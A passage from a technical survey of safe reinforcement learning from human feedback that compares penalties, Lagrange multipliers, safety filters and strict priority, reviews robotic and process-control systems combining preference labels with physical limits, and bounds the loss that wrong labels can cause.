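maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ −m

The safety margin m was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two. Over the three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. The paper also tested seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the intermediate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier when GPT-4 judged the responses.

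Learned costs can be negative, so when a constraint limits the average cost, a very safe response can offset a harmful one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation. If two responses have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and the constraint holds, although the second response is unsafe. To prevent this, they count every negative cost as zero. They tested this change on a model that already met the average limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make the model safer, but training with negative costs set to zero reduced the number of unsafe responses.

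Like a fixed penalty, a margin of 3 is hard to interpret because it is in units of a learned model, in this case a cost whose scale depends on how consistent the safety labels are. A budget that lets 10% of runs exceed the speed limit doesn't have this problem, since it means the same thing whoever labels the clips. The cost model can also be wrong about which responses are harmful.

### Constrained GRPO: combining the signals

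The scale of each signal matters again when an algorithm adds reward and cost. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which El Mansouri and colleagues tested with noisy rewards, standardises scores within a group of attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds multipliers to this algorithm. Each cost is 1 for an attempt that breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so a budget of 0.01 allows violations in 1% of attempts.

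The multipliers can enter before or after the standardisation. If the algorithm first combines reward and costs into one score and then standardises it, Girgis and colleagues prove that the effective weight on signal k is

λₖσₖ / σ

where σₖ is the standard deviation of that signal within the group and σ is the standard deviation of the combined score. A signal that varies a lot counts for more than its multiplier implies, and changing one multiplier changes σ and hence the weight on every other signal. If the algorithm standardises each signal separately and then combines them, the weight on each standardised signal is just λₖ.

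Standardising each signal first largely removes the unit problem from the cart example. Suppose half the runs in a group are at 2 m/s and half at 3 m/s. Without label flips, the learned rewards differ by 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standardised gap is 2. With 20% of labels flipped, the rewards differ by 0.57 and have a standard deviation of 0.285, so the standardised gap is still 2. The standardised cost gap is also 2, so any weight on cost above the weight on reward favours 2 m/s in both cases. But when all the runs in a group are about equally good, dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies differences that may be only errors in the learned reward.

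In their main test, Girgis and colleagues had a small vision-language model plan a car's path on a driving benchmark. They targeted 99% compliance with each of three rules: cause no collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction. The table shows results on real scenes.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stayed in drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
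| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| GRPO, any violation sets the reward to zero | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Multipliers, signals combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Multipliers, signals standardised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

Standardising first gave the best overall score, but the car still left the drivable area in 7% of scenes, above the 1% limit. On harder synthetic scenes, it did so in 17%. A multiplier that keeps rising does not guarantee that the policy will ever meet the limit.

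The reward that dropped to zero after any violation did worse than no reinforcement learning. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to a lost learning signal. Two attempts that break a rule both score zero even if one was closer to acceptable, so the agent can't learn from the difference. This is a good reason not to build a hard limit into the reward, but it does not count against hard constraints in general. Unlike a zero reward, a safety filter blocks actions, and it can leave the rest of the reward intact.

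In a simpler test, an agent crossed a grid with a 1% limit on stepping in lava. Combining the signals before standardising them pushed violations almost to zero early in training, and the agent ended up worse at its task. Standardising them first let violations rise to the limit, which Girgis and colleagues count as an advantage. That makes sense if violations are a tolerable nuisance, but if each one could injure someone, staying below the limit would be worth the loss in task performance.

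### Strict priority

Under strict priority, no amount of preference reward can make up for violating the constraint. The cart cannot choose 3 m/s, so it chooses between 1 and 2 m/s using the annotators' scores. It drives at 2 m/s whether the annotators favour 3 m/s by 0.57, 1 or 4.6. A safety filter is enough to impose this rule if the constraint is known and an allowed action always exists.

When every policy carries some risk, an agent can still rank them by lexicographic ordering, which compares policies on safety first and uses reward only to break ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that learn such policies. Designers do not need to know beforehand how much safety is achievable, as they would to set a budget, but the algorithms do not guarantee safety while they learn.

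*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains why no single reward can express this ordering. Standard utility theory assumes continuity, which means that given a good, a middling and a terrible outcome, some gamble between the good and terrible ones is as attractive as the middling one. The paper replaces continuity with an axiom called Safety First, under which any added chance of the terrible outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. The agent then needs two numbers, one for safety and one for reward. A fixed penalty can only approximate this ordering. With a penalty of 1,000, the cart still drives at 2 m/s when the fault rate is one in 2,000, and with a penalty of a million it still does so when the rate is one in two million.

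The axiom is too strict for most machines if taken literally. If a command for 2 m/s had one chance in a billion of producing 3 m/s, the cart would have to choose 1 m/s, and if standing still were even safer, it would never move. Skalse and colleagues' algorithms therefore include a tolerance τ, and treat actions as equally safe if their safety values differ by no more than τ. They prove that the resulting loss of safety is at most τ/(1 − γ) in the long run, where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, that allows up to 0.1 discounted violations per run, which equals the cart's entire budget. But because τ limits the loss of safety directly, more consistent annotators cannot raise that limit.

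Learning with strict priority is also harder in practice. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that this equation does not apply to several earlier methods, which therefore lack guarantees and sometimes fail to reach the goal.

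### Graded and uncertain limits

Soft weighting makes more sense where a limit has no clear threshold. If people dislike a cart that passes within a metre of their desks, passing at 99 cm is barely worse than passing at 101 cm, and a ban at one metre would force long detours for almost no benefit. Ramirez and colleagues accept this argument for preferences and for measures with no clear threshold.

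Uncertainty about a limit is harder to handle. If the floor is occasionally slippery and the cart can brake at only 1 m/s² there, a hard limit that covers the worst case reduces its top speed to about 1.7 m/s everywhere. A soft penalty could let the cart drive at 2 m/s where slippery patches are rare, which would make deliveries faster but add a small risk.

Supporters of strict priority reply that somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that the annotators are poorly placed to do so because they watch clips of an empty aisle, which show nothing about the floor. With a fixed penalty, the annotators' enthusiasm for speed would still influence how much risk the cart takes. An engineer who sets a maximum stopping distance makes the decision once, in metres, and other people can check it. Ramirez and colleagues add that lowering a penalty relaxes a requirement just as raising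 a limit does, but can be mistaken for routine tuning.

This reply is convincing for stopping distances but much less so for comfort, which annotators can judge better than engineers can. A cart can use all three rules at once, with a filter for its stopping distance, a multiplier that limits how often it brakes sharply, and a modest penalty for passing close to desks. If a slippery floor makes the braking figure uncertain, the engineer can measure the floor or lower the speed limit there, without asking the annotators to rate how bad a collision would be.

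## Systems that put known physical limits around human feedback

Several systems combine human feedback with known physical limits, but few keep the two as separate as the warehouse cart's filter does. The first system to combine preferences with a barrier-function filter was a four-legged robot, and it used people's labels to set how much margin the filter keeps. A later driving system uses a learned estimate to choose between a person's action and a traffic model's. Three recent systems, for a drone, a household robot and a bioreactor, have no filter that checks every command. None of the five studies measured how results change as the share of wrong labels rises.

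| System | Known limit | How the limit applies | Source of feedback | Test with worse feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot (2022) | Distance from obstacles | Safety filter with settings that a user tunes | One user | None |
| Simulated car (2024) | Following distances and lane changes | Traffic model replaces some human actions | Drivers who take over | Skilled and unskilled drivers |
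| Acrobatic drone (2025) | Thrust, motor response and air resistance | Simulator reproduces them | One annotator | None |
| Household robot (2025) | Collisions and stability | Checks on the robot's plan | People's instructions and adjustments | None |
| Penicillin reactor (2026) | Biomass concentration | Labelling rules and a penalty | A process expert and automatic rules | None |

### A filter with a margin that people tune

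In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2022) were the first to tune a control barrier function with human preferences. Their robot, a Unitree A1, used its cameras to locate obstacles and had to walk between them to a goal. This is risky because the legs do not follow speed commands exactly and the camera-based estimates of the obstacles' positions are inaccurate.

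The robot's filter picks the command v closest to the one that the navigation controller proposes, subject to a barrier condition with three extra allowances:

ḣ(x, v) − φ‖G‖² − a − b‖v‖ ≥ −αh(x)

Here h is the measured distance to an obstacle, minus the robot's size, the obstacle's size and a fixed clearance that applies in full when the robot faces the obstacle. G is how strongly a command changes h. The φ term allows for errors in following commands, and the a and b terms allow for errors in locating obstacles. The b term grows with the size of the command. As before, a larger α makes the filter looser, while a larger φ, a or b makes it stricter.

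Cosner and colleagues proved that if a and b are large enough, the robot stays within a known distance of the safe set despite both kinds of error. They calculated a and b from worst-case assumptions and tested these values in simulation. The robot stayed safe but made no progress towards the goal.

They therefore let a user choose the settings. Their algorithm, Safety-Aware LineCoSpar, searches a grid of 13,310 combinations of α, φ, a and b. In each round the robot makes three trials with different combinations. The user compares the trials for performance and labels each one safe or unsafe. The algorithm then estimates a score r for each combination. For the comparisons it uses the Bradley–Terry model, with each difference in scores divided by a noise constant c_p, which has the same role as 1/β in B-Pref's simulated annotators. For the safety labels it assumes this probability:

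P(A labelled unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₀ − r(A))/c_o))

Here r₀ is the score that divides safe from unsafe, and c_o sets how noisy the safety labels are. If a combination scores 1 above r₀, the user labels it unsafe 27% of the time when c_o is 1, but less than 1% of the time when c_o is 0.2. Cosner and colleagues fixed both noise constants in advance instead of estimating them from the labels.

The algorithm also assumes that similar combinations have similar scores, so each label affects the estimates for nearby combinations. To choose the next trials, it draws random scores consistent with the labels so far and picks the combinations with the highest scores. It considers only combinations whose estimated score is at least half a standard deviation above r₀. Under the model, each of these has at least a 69% chance of being safe. On artificial score functions, this restriction reduced the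 number of unsafe trials and hardly affected how well the algorithm found the best combination.

A 31% chance of an unsafe trial would be unacceptable for many machines. Cosner and colleagues call their method "safety-aware" because it treats unsafe trials as undesirable, whereas stricter methods treat them as catastrophic and are designed to prevent them. Tolerating some unsafe trials is more reasonable for their robot because its forward speed was capped at 0.3 m/s.

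The user gave feedback on 30 rounds in simulation, seven rounds indoors, and three rounds outdoors on grass. In the simulation, Cosner and colleagues shifted the measured positions of the obstacles by 0.1 m to imitate camera errors. The last column of the table gives the margin h at which the filter stops a robot walking straight at an obstacle. This margin is (φ + a)/α, which follows from the barrier condition.

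| Settings | Trials in this stage | α | φ | a | b | Stops at h = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case calculation | – | 2 | 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.485 | 0.28 m |
| User's choice after simulation | 90 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.37 m |
| User's choice after indoor trials | 21 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 m |
| User's choice after outdoor trials | 9 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.10 m |

The robot got past the obstacles with each of the user's choices. The worst-case settings would not have stopped it any further from an obstacle straight ahead than the user's first choice. The worst-case settings probably failed because their large b restricts every movement, including turning away from an obstacle. The user could not have chosen that value of b, because the search only allowed values up to 0.05.

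### What label errors can do to the margin

Unlike the cart's filter, this robot's filter depends on the person giving feedback. Between the indoor and outdoor trials, the user's feedback reduced the stopping margin from 0.25 m to 0.10 m, the same size as the camera error in the simulation. The fixed clearance remained, and the user may have been right that the robot could safely walk closer, but nine trials are little evidence for that. A combination that causes a collision in one trial in ten will look safe in a single trial 90% of the time, even to a perfectly attentive user.

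The user's preferences can also affect the safety estimate, because both kinds of label determine the same score. The algorithm assumes that an unsafe combination is always worse than a safe one. If the user prefers a trial in which the robot walks briskly past an obstacle, the score of that combination rises, and so does its estimated chance of being safe. This is appropriate when the user sees the danger and takes it into account, but not when the user can't see it.

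The same could happen to the 0.2 m that the cart's filter subtracts from each distance reading to allow for sensor errors. If the designers let annotators choose this allowance while watching clips of an empty aisle, the annotators would probably choose zero, since the cart could then drive at 2.45 m/s instead of 2.28 m/s. The next time the sensor overstated the distance to a person by 0.2 m, the cart could hit them at 0.9 m/s even with its filter on.

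Cosner and colleagues write that their approach to tuning the robot relaxes the robust safety requirements of a provably safe controller. Any positive values of the four settings still give some robustness to errors, but the proof no longer covers errors of the size that the designers had assumed. *POLAR* (2022), a software toolbox for preference learning in robotics, therefore overstates the result when it describes the tuning as "still preserving safety guarantees".

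Designers who want to keep the guarantee could let users choose only among combinations that satisfy the worst-case calculation. For this robot, they would first need better cameras or a less pessimistic calculation, because the combination that Cosner and colleagues tested left it stuck. Cosner and colleagues allowed for noisy labels in their formulas but did not test how incorrect labels affect the final settings.

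### A traffic model as an alternative to a human driver

Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, use physical knowledge to protect a learning car from bad human driving. They tested their method, physics-enhanced reinforcement learning with human feedback (PE-RLHF), in a driving simulator. A person watches the car and takes over when it drives badly. The feedback therefore consists of interventions and demonstrations rather than preference comparisons, and an error in it is a bad manoeuvre.

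The physical knowledge comes from two standard traffic models. The intelligent driver model sets the car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the vehicle in front and the speed difference Δv:

acceleration = A[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv/(2√(AB)))

A is the maximum acceleration, B a comfortable braking rate, v₀ the desired speed, s₀ the gap at standstill and T the time gap to the vehicle in front. Huang and colleagues set s₀ to 10 m and T to 1.5 seconds. If both vehicles drive at 10 m/s, s\* is 25 m, and the model never accelerates at gaps of 25 m or less. The second model, MOBIL, determines when to change lanes by weighing the car's own gain in acceleration against the effect on the drivers behind it. Both models describe sensible driving in ordinary traffic but, unlike a barrier function, neither defines a set of forbidden actions.

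When the person takes over, several neural networks estimate the return that would follow the person's action and the traffic model's action, and the system averages the estimates for each. It carries out the person's action if that action's average is at least 0.5 higher, and the traffic model's action otherwise. When nobody takes over, the car carries out its own action without any check.

Huang and colleagues claim that this gives the car a performance floor. They offer a proof that a policy that always picks the better of the two actions has an expected return at least as high as the traffic model's. However, the floor is less solid than it sounds, for several reasons:

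- The proof compares true values, but the system has only estimates, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations.
- In the training formula, the networks estimate an action's value on the assumption that an expert drives afterwards. They can therefore overrate a manoeuvre that only an expert could finish, like the annotators who preferred the cliff road for a clumsy car.
- The proof concerns the mixture of human and traffic-model actions that the car learns from. It does not cover the policy that the car has learned, which drives alone in the tests.
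- The floor applies to return, which rewards progress, speed and arrival. A separate cost counts collisions.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with good and poor feedback by comparing drivers who had at least 20 hours of practice in the simulator with drivers who had less than one hour. They also tested HACO, an earlier method that learns from takeovers without a traffic model. Collision cost rises by 1 for every time step the car is in a collision. The last column divides the average collision cost by the average distance travelled.

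| Method and human driver | Total collision cost in training | Return in tests | Runs that reached the destination | Collision cost per test run | Collision cost per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic model alone | – | 206 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| HACO, unskilled | 166 | 297 | 75% | 1.88 | 1.26 |
| HACO, skilled | 37 | 341 | 82% | 1.45 | 0.83 |
| PE-RLHF, unskilled | 35 | 376 | 83% | 0.77 | 0.44 |
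| PE-RLHF, skilled | 17 | 391 | 85% | 0.47 | 0.27 |

Poor feedback did much less damage with the traffic model than without it. With unskilled drivers, collision cost during training was about a fifth of HACO's, and the return stayed well above the claimed floor. But the trained car's collision cost per test run was 0.77, compared with 0.49 for the traffic model alone, so the floor did not hold for collisions. The gap is partly because the traffic model often got stuck behind broken-down vehicles and traffic cones. Per 100 m, the two had about the same collision cost.

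The system's choices between actions also suggest that it detected some bad driving. It used the skilled drivers' actions in 60–70% of cases throughout training. For the unskilled drivers, the share started at a similar level and fell almost to zero after about 25,000 of the 30,000 training steps. Huang and colleagues suggest that these drivers became tired or inconsistent.

This is the only one of the five systems tested with both better and worse feedback, and the result is encouraging. However, neither group's error rate is known, and each result averages only three training runs. The method also shares a weakness with RIME and other filters for wrong labels. Its value networks learn from an initial period of demonstrations, and if these contain a bad habit, the networks will probably rate it highly and let it through later.

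### Limits built into a simulator

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a small drone to fly continuous vertical loops. The limits in their system are ones the drone cannot exceed. The simulator models the drone's thrust, motor delay and aerodynamic forces. The policy controls total thrust and rotation rates, and a lower-level controller turns these commands into motor speeds. The system has no safety filter, and the training method does not forbid actions that are possible but harmful, such as flying too close to a wall.

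One person gave all the human labels, judging 1,064 pairs of simulated clips and answering "I can't tell" for 64, which left 1,000 usable labels. Labelling and training together took under five hours. The resulting policy flew the loops on a real 220 g drone without further training. Merk and colleagues also used human preferences to teach the drone a vertical figure of eight, for which they had no hand-written reward.

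The annotator had also written a reward formula for the loops by hand, but the labels agreed with it only 60.7% of the time, excluding ties. Merk and colleagues attribute this to the formula's inability to fully capture smoothness, timing and visual impression. That is plausible, but they did not compare annotators with one another, so the figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from labeling mistakes. They also note that annotators cannot see rotation rates or energy use. Limits on such quantities, like the torque penalty that Christiano and colleagues removed, have to come from somewhere other than the labels.

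Their learning method does allow for uncertainty. It trains five reward models and treats the total score of each clip as a normal distribution, with a mean m and a standard deviation s that depend on the models' predictions. The chance that clip A is better than clip B is then

P(A ≻ B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1, this chance is 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. A label that contradicts an uncertain prediction therefore changes the models less abruptly than one that contradicts a confident prediction.

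With 1,000 synthetic labels, this method reached 88.4% of the return of a policy trained directly on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard preference-based method. A program computed these labels from the hand-written reward, so they contained no errors, and the improvement does not show that the method copes with wrong labels. Like TREND's three models, the five models cannot correct a shared bias.

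The method adds a bonus to the reward wherever the five models disagree, so that the drone explores behaviour the labels give little information about. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real drone the bonus would encourage manoeuvres that nobody has judged, so training would need a safety filter.

### Checks on a household robot's plan

*In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns how a particular person likes a table tidied or a car unloaded. People tell the robot what they want or rearrange the objects themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, summarises these preferences and writes a plan. The model receives the preferences as text and takes them into account in later plans. The system does not use reinforcement learning to train a policy.

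The system accounts for physical limits in two places. Before the robot acts, a separate program calculates where each object should go and checks for collisions and instability. If a step fails while the robot is carrying out the plan, for example because it tried to put something into a closed container, the language model receives a text report of the failure so that it can revise the plan.

Giving the geometry to a separate program helped. In a test with three to five objects, this approach placed everything on a table without collisions every time, while a method that left the positions to a language model succeeded 57% of the time. The language model remained the weaker part because, as the number of objects grew, its plans became much less logical and sometimes included actions that did not exist.

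This arrangement can block a mistaken preference only when acting on it would violate a known physical limit. If somebody asks for all the glasses in one tall stack, the stability check can reject the stack before the robot builds it. But the robot will put the glasses in the wrong cupboard if somebody asks for that by mistake, because the plan is physically sound.

The reports of failures can also depend on people. The simulator provides them in simulation, but Li and colleagues say that in the real world, human observers report violations of physical constraints as well as their preferences. An observer who misses a wobbling stack therefore also weakens the physical check. In the simulated experiments, the researchers supplied a clear preference for each task and did not test contradictory or mistaken feedback. They also had a real robot arm tidy a table, but did not report its failure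 rate.

### A limit taught through labels and penalties

*Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback* (Gerold, Brandner and Lucia, 2026) studies a simulated reactor in which microorganisms produce penicillin. The concentration of microorganisms must not exceed 3.7 mol/L, because above that they may run short of oxygen. The controller adjusts only how fast nutrients flow in. It learns about the limit from preference labels, a penalty in the reward, or both, but nothing blocks a command that would break the limit.

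Gerold and colleagues collected 2,133 preferences between ten-minute segments. They watched a process expert label segments, then automated the clearest rules. A segment that breaks the limit loses to one that does not, and two that both break it count as equal. Other rules count against a segment with too much nutrient, which slows growth, and favour a segment that starts with more penicillin than the other ends with. The expert decided the remaining cases, such as whether more penicillin now is better than more microorganisms that could produce it later.

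Automatic rules like these are a sensible use of a known limit because they remove labelling mistakes from the comparisons they cover. But counting all violations as equal loses information, as the zero reward in Girgis and colleagues' driving test did. A segment that barely exceeds 3.7 mol/L ties with one that far exceeds it. The learned reward did penalise violations, but much less strongly, relative to its other differences, than a hand-written reward with a penalty weight of 20.

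The researchers started with a neural network that imperfectly imitated a conventional planning controller. They improved it with the learned reward, the hand-written reward, or the sum of a hand-written and a learned part. For each reward, they trained 25 controllers and reported the best three, each tested from 100 starting conditions. The return in the table measures penicillin production and smooth control but does not penalize violations.

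| Controller | Violations | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional planning controller | 0 | 116.2 |
| Neural network before improvement | 3 | 96.4 |
| Best three with learned reward | 0 | 106.8, 106.5, 103.5 |
| Best three with hand-written reward | 0 | 108.9, 105.8, 104.2 |
| Best three with combined reward | 0 | 110.1, 104.3, 100.9 |

All nine controllers improved on the original network and stayed within the limit. The combined reward produced the best single controller but had the lowest average of the three rewards. These differences are small compared with the variation between starting conditions (a standard deviation of around 20), so the results do not show that any of the rewards is better than the others.

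The evidence on safety is also limited. The original network had only three violations, which left little room for improvement, and the table does not include the other 22 controllers trained with each reward. Even a single controller chosen in advance that completed 100 runs without a violation could still have a true violation rate of up to about 3%. Gerold and colleagues compared different rewards, segment lengths, and a method that trains the policy directly on preferences, but they did not study the effect of wrong labels.

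The conventional planning controller had no violations and the highest return. Gerold and colleagues want to replace such controllers because solving an optimisation problem at every step can take too long for complex processes. A filter that checks only whether the next nutrient command would lead to a violation might need less computation, though it would still need a reliable model of the reactor. The expert could then focus on labelling the trade-off between producing penicillin now and producing it later, for which there is no known limit.

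## What a correct constraint prevents when the labels are wrong

If a constraint is correct and a filter enforces it at every step, wrong labels cannot cause a violation, but they still influence which permitted behaviour the agent settles on. The resulting loss has an upper limit that depends on how badly the learned reward misjudges the permitted behaviours and how much those behaviours differ in true value. For the warehouse cart, a correct speed limit reduces the worst possible loss from 6 to 1. This argument fails if the constraint's numbers are wrong, for example because nobody allowed for a slippery floor.

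### The bound and its proof

Let F be the set of feasible policies. V(π) is the true value that a policy π earns on average, and V̂(π) is the learned reward that it earns on average. Let π* be the feasible policy with the highest V, and π̂ the feasible policy with the highest V̂, which is the one that training looks for. The loss is V(π*) − V(π̂). If the learned reward misjudges no feasible policy by more than ε, then

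V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2ε

The proof takes three steps:

1. V(π*) ≤ V̂(π*) + ε, because the estimate for π* is off by at most ε.
2. V̂(π*) ≤ V̂(π̂), because π̂ has the highest estimate in F.
3. V̂(π̂) ≤ V(π̂) + ε, because the estimate for π̂ is also off by at most ε.

Together these give V(π*) ≤ V(π̂) + 2ε. Because π* and π̂ are both in the feasible set F, the loss V(π*) − V(π̂) also cannot exceed the gap in true value between the best and worst policies in F. This second limit holds even if an adversary wrote all the labels.

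The proof uses the errors for only two policies, π* and π̂. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version with a separate error for each policy, in which the loss is at most the sum of the errors for these two. The other policies' errors matter only because nobody knows in advance which policy will score highest.

Training rarely finds π̂ exactly. If the final policy's learned reward falls short of the maximum by δ, the bound becomes 2ε + δ. Oh and colleagues' theorem on perfect filters shows that filtering need not stop δ from becoming small.

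The arbitrary zero point of a learned reward doesn't weaken the bound either. Adding the same constant to every estimate leaves π̂ unchanged, so the bound still holds if we measure the largest error after adding the constant that minimizes it.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a sharper bound for any choice that relies on estimated values. Applied to feasible policies, it is

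loss ≤ min [V(π*) − V̂(π)] + max [V̂(π) − V(π)]

where the minimum and the maximum each range over all policies π in F. The minimum is small if at least one good policy has an estimate that is not far too low. The maximum is small only if no feasible policy has an estimate that is far too high. A single large overestimate can therefore cause a large loss, while underestimates do little harm as long as one good policy escapes them. A constraint helps by removing policies from the maximum.

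### The cart's losses

The speeds 1, 2 and 3 m/s have true values of 0, 1 and −5. The table compares the annotators' biased scores with a worse set that also swaps the scores of 1 and 2 m/s. The loss is relative to the best speed the limit allows.

| Scores for 1, 2 and 3 m/s | Speed limit | Speed chosen | Loss | Twice the largest error | Spread of true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | None | 3 m/s | 6 | 7 | 6 |
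| 0, 1, 2 | 2 m/s | 2 m/s | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 2 | None | 3 m/s | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 2 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With the biased labels alone, the cart drives at 3 m/s and loses 6. The limit removes the only speed the annotators misjudged, so the loss falls to zero. If the labels also swap the two safe speeds, the cart drives at 1 m/s and loses 1. Buckman and colleagues' bound equals the actual loss in all four cases, because the labels overrate no permitted speed more than the one the cart chooses.

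With the limit in place, only the comparison between 1 and 2 m/s matters. Suppose the annotators judge this pair by the true values and random slips reverse 20% of their labels. Each label then has a 64% chance of favouring 2 m/s. The cart ends up at the wrong speed 17% of the time with 11 labels on this pair, and about 0.2% of the time with 101. If most annotators wrongly preferred 1 m/s, extra labels would not help, and the cart would lose 1 in true value on every run.

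### Smaller feasible sets and overly tight limits

Removing policies from F never raises the largest error or the spread, so it never raises the bound. The loss itself can still rise. Suppose the cart can also drive at 1.5 m/s, with a true value of 0.5, but the annotators score it at −0.5 because the camera shook in those clips. They score 1 and 2 m/s correctly. With a limit of 2 m/s, the cart chooses 2 m/s and loses nothing. With a limit of 1.5 m/s, it chooses 1 m/s, although 1.5 m/s would be better by 0.5. The tighter limit halves the spread from 1 to 0.5 but raises the loss from 0 to 0.5, because it removes 2 m/s, which the annotators had scored correctly.

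The loss also doesn't count the reward the cart forgoes because of the limit. A limit of 1 m/s would leave the cart with only one speed, so wrong labels could not make it choose a worse one. But the cart would earn 0 on every run, the same as it earns under the 2 m/s limit when the labels are at their worst. Tightening the limit to protect against bad labels would therefore make a possible loss certain. Doubt about the brakes is a much better reason to tighten it.

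Experiments with known rewards show that the amount of reward lost to tight limits varies. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that rely on images of their surroundings, reports lower rewards under tighter safety limits for agents trained with a Lagrange multiplier. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) varied a safety budget, which sets how much risk a shield may accept. In one simulated train task, cutting the budget from 1 to one hundred-millionth left the average return at about 7, with no crashes at any budget tested. In another experiment, cutting it from 0.1 to 0.001 lowered the return from 10.2 to 9.4 and the average number of crashes in training from 124 to 0.3. Each result averages only three runs.

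### Harm within the limit

Behaviour can satisfy every constraint and still be unwanted. Suppose the cart can take the main aisle or a short cut between desks, at 2 m/s on both routes. The main aisle has a true value of 1, and the short cut has a true value of 0.2 because it disturbs the people working there. Annotators who watch silent clips score the short cut 0.3 higher than the main aisle. The cart learns to take the short cut on every run and loses 0.8 in true value each time, without breaking the stopping-distance rule.

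*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) shows how hard it is to rule out reward hacking. The paper calls a learned or hand-written reward unhackable if no policy change that raises it lowers the true value. When the agent may choose any policy, including randomized ones, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true value does or if one of the two is constant.

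*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem for any set of policies that allows small adjustments in every direction. A safety filter still allows these adjustments if we treat it as part of the environment, because the agent can propose any action in any state. The theorem therefore applies to the filtered environment. However, it shows only that the learned reward reverses the order of some pair of policies, which may be two mediocre policies that the agent would never settle on.

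When the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, a reward can be unhackable without ranking them all correctly, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* identifies. A designer could therefore offer the cart a short list of approved driving styles, but fallible labels might still not produce such a reward.

### Pressing against the limit

Annotators who prefer behavior beyond a limit also push the agent up to that limit. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for limits on expected cost in problems with finitely many states and actions. If at least one policy is feasible but every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the cost limit, the best feasible policy always reaches the limit exactly.

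The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best feasible policy left some of the budget unused. Mixing in a small enough share of a policy that maximises reward without the constraint would raise the reward while keeping the average cost within the budget, so the original policy would not be the best feasible one.

Fan and colleagues turn this into a training method that raises a policy's cost whenever that cost is below the budget. On a simulated navigation task, the method earned more reward than the alternatives and kept the cost closer to the budget. Using up the budget is sensible if the reward is right, but with the cart's biased labels, every fast run that the budget allows lowers the true value.

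A hard limit prevents the cart from driving too fast to stop, but biased labels can still push it up to that limit. If the cart could choose any speed and the annotators always preferred a faster one, it would drive at 2.45 m/s, the highest speed from which it can stop within its sensor range. At 2 m/s, it could still stop in time if its braking weakened from 2 to 1.33 m/s², but at 2.45 m/s, any loss of braking would make it overshoot. Biased labels therefore make any mistake in the constraint more dangerous, even though they cannot change the constraint.

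Frequent corrections by the filter are an easily measured warning sign of this. Oh and colleagues note earlier reports that policies without information about their filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. The sign is ambiguous because action aliasing can also cause frequent corrections, by giving the agent no reason to avoid proposing forbidden actions.

### Harms that no constraint covers

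The spread of true value among permitted behaviours stays small only if the constraints exclude the disasters. The stopping-distance rule does not prevent loads from falling off in corners. Suppose that cornering at 2 m/s with a tall load has a true value of −20, because the load could fall on someone. The spread is then 21 instead of 1, and annotators who have watched only empty carts have no reason to prefer slower cornering. The cart could therefore cause the worst outcome while obeying every rule its designers wrote, even if all those rules are correct.

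Labels are the only protection against harms missing from the list of constraints, so before collecting preferences it is worth asking engineers and warehouse staff how the cart could injure somebody. Once they have named a danger, they can often write a rule for it, such as a lower cornering speed for tall loads.

### What annotators never see

A filter also changes which behavior gets labeled. If it blocks 3 m/s during training, annotators compare only clips at 1 and 2 m/s, so the learned reward for 3 m/s is an extrapolation from those comparisons.

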